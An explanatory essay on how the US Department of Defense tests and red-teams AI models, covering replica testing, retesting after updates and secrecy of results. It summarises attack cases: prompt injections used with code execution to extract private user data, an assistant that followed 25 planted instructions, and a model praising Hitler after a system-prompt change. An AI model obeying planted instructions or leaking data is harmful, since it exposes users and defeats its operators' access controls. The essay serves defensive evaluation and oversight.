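DoD's operational test office, which checks whether military equipment works in realistic conditions, has a manual on testing AI. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reports that the manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. This helps catch a model that does well only because it was trained on the test data. But Courtney, a Navy lieutenant giving his own views, points out that neither the manual nor the 2026 defence act makes adversarial red teaming a required phase of model testing.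 A system could pass its performance tests, including tests on unfamiliar inputs, and still be easy for an enemy to mislead. He recommends requiring every program to pass a red-teaming stage.

### Does a replica behave like the real system?

Testing an unclassified replica lets an agency use many more testers, because they don't need clearances. Five cleared testers who each made one attempt a minute, eight hours a day for ten days, would make 24,000 attempts. The 2025 competition had 75 times as many. A small number of skilled contestants also had a disproportionate influence on the results in 2026, and a five-person team may not include anyone as skilled.

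The replica's results may not carry over, however. Microsoft's red team had attacked more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team's account of this work, warns that attacks on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testing only the model misses weaknesses elsewhere. One product processed video with an outdated library, so a malicious file could have given an attacker access to internal resources, although nothing was wrong with the model. In another operation, the team extracted private user data by combining hand-written prompt injections with the product's own ability to run code.

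The account is a company's description of its own work, and it gives case studies and lessons instead of success rates. It is still good evidence that the same model can be open to different attacks in different applications. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies in *From Models to Services* and found a related weakness, that researchers had evaluated defences on production services less than half as often as attacks. They also cite work showing that components around a model, such as output filters, can create leaks that invalidate privacy guarantees proven for the model alone.

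A classified system's surroundings, such as its folder permissions and the reports its users search, differ from those of an unclassified replica. The weights often differ too, because the agency has trained the model on its own reports.

Testing a replica can reveal attacks that also work on the real system. In the 2025 competition, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same company, and attacks that beat the strongest models tended to beat weaker ones too. An attack that works on the replica therefore deserves attention even if nobody has tried it on the real system. An attack's failure on the replica is much weaker evidence about the real system, which may have a weakness that the replica lacks.

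This suggests using the crowd to collect attacks on the replica, then having cleared testers take the successful ones to the classified side and adapt them. Tests of folders and permissions still have to run on the live system. Dividing the work this way costs more than either test alone, and the cleared testers have to know enough about machine learning to change an attack that fails on the first attempt.

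### What happens after an update?

A test result applies to the version the team attacked. According to Courtney, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told DoD in January 2026 to make the latest models available to its users within 30 days of public release. Courtney says authorization usually takes three to six months or longer. If DoD met the deadline without changing its procedures, a new model would be in use long before anyone had finished examining it. Hegseth's memorandum also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Testing could be among them, since Congress has not made adversarial red teaming compulsory.

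A test result can become outdated even if the model's weights stay the same. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, gives the example of Grok, which praised Hitler in 2025 after xAI updated its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). A hash of the weights would have been the same before and after. An agency therefore needs to retest when the supplier changes a prompt, a filter or a setting.

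The agency also has to know when something has changed. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit from mid-2024 in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. A customer who looked at individual answers would not have noticed. An agency that runs its own copy of a model can compare hashes. If a supplier runs the model in a cloud, the agency can send the same prompts at intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues also review research on a similar test, which compared a service's answers with those of the original weights and typically detected an altered model about 77 percent of the time. Such a test is useful for raising an alarm but too unreliable to prove that nothing has changed.

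The usual reply is continuous testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, because a repair can introduce new weaknesses. Software can replay every old attack on each new version overnight, which would catch a weakness that a supplier had fixed and then accidentally reintroduced. But the old attacks are a fixed set, and the defences that failed in Nasr and colleagues' study had previously passed tests of that kind. Each round therefore needs some new attacks as well.

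An agency also cannot add up clean results from different versions of a model unless all the versions behave alike. If they do, and each of 12 versions withstands 300 attempts, the combined 3,600 attempts put the success rate of attacks below 0.1 percent. Otherwise, the newest version's rate has to be judged from its own 300 attempts, and could still be 1 percent.

Limits on what the model can reach depend less on the model's version. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output at all. In the retest described earlier, the assistant followed 25 planted instructions, but the tools carried out none of them. A program blocked the actions by comparing the folder's readers with everything the assistant had read, and engineers can check that program directly. If the tools had instead blocked the actions by chance, a failure rate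 as high as 11 percent would still be plausible after 25 clean results. The program gives the same protection when a new model replaces the old one, as long as nobody adds a tool that bypasses it.

This is the strongest response to the problem of updates, but an answer can be misleading without breaking any access rule, so testers still have to check each new version for misleading answers.

### Results that outsiders can't check

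The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ*, about an earlier chatbot for unclassified work, states that a certified DoD red team "performed extensive tests and assessments" on the system and its models. Outsiders can learn from this that a test took place, but not what the team tried or found. The full results of a test on a classified system are also classified.

Secrecy makes weak tests hard to tell from strong ones. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that red teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They were writing about the AI industry, where outsiders can at least attack the public product themselves, but they cannot legally do that to a model on SIPRNet.

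DoD can reply that the people who need the results have clearances. Authorizing officials, inspectors general and congressional committees can read a Secret report, and a second agency can repeat the attacks. But the armed services often don't rely on each other's testing. In Courtney's example, the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine failures, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers wouldn't even have to look at the Air Force's results, because each service sets its own sample sizes, attack scenarios and standards of evidence.

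Courtney proposes that every model moving between services come with a standard file that includes the results of adversarial tests. Low-risk office tools could then get through an automated check in 72 hours. The receiving service would conduct a 15-day review of models that support missions, and weapons would still go through the full procedure. Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing models, but it isn't due until June 2027.

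Sharing test evidence between offices would save time, and a second team might notice what the first one missed. But if ten offices accept one test without repeating any of it, a weakness the first team overlooked ends up on ten networks. The receiving office should probably repeat a sample of the attacks and add some against its own documents and tools.

DoD could publish more about its tests than it does without revealing the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published success rates for 13 named models, the rules of the contest and the software for running it. They shared most of the successful attacks only with the companies concerned and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. For a classified system, DoD could publish the number of testers and attempts, the access testers had, and how often they succeeded. Even a success rate could help an enemy choose a target, so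 DoD might reasonably wait until it has repaired the weaknesses and retested the system.
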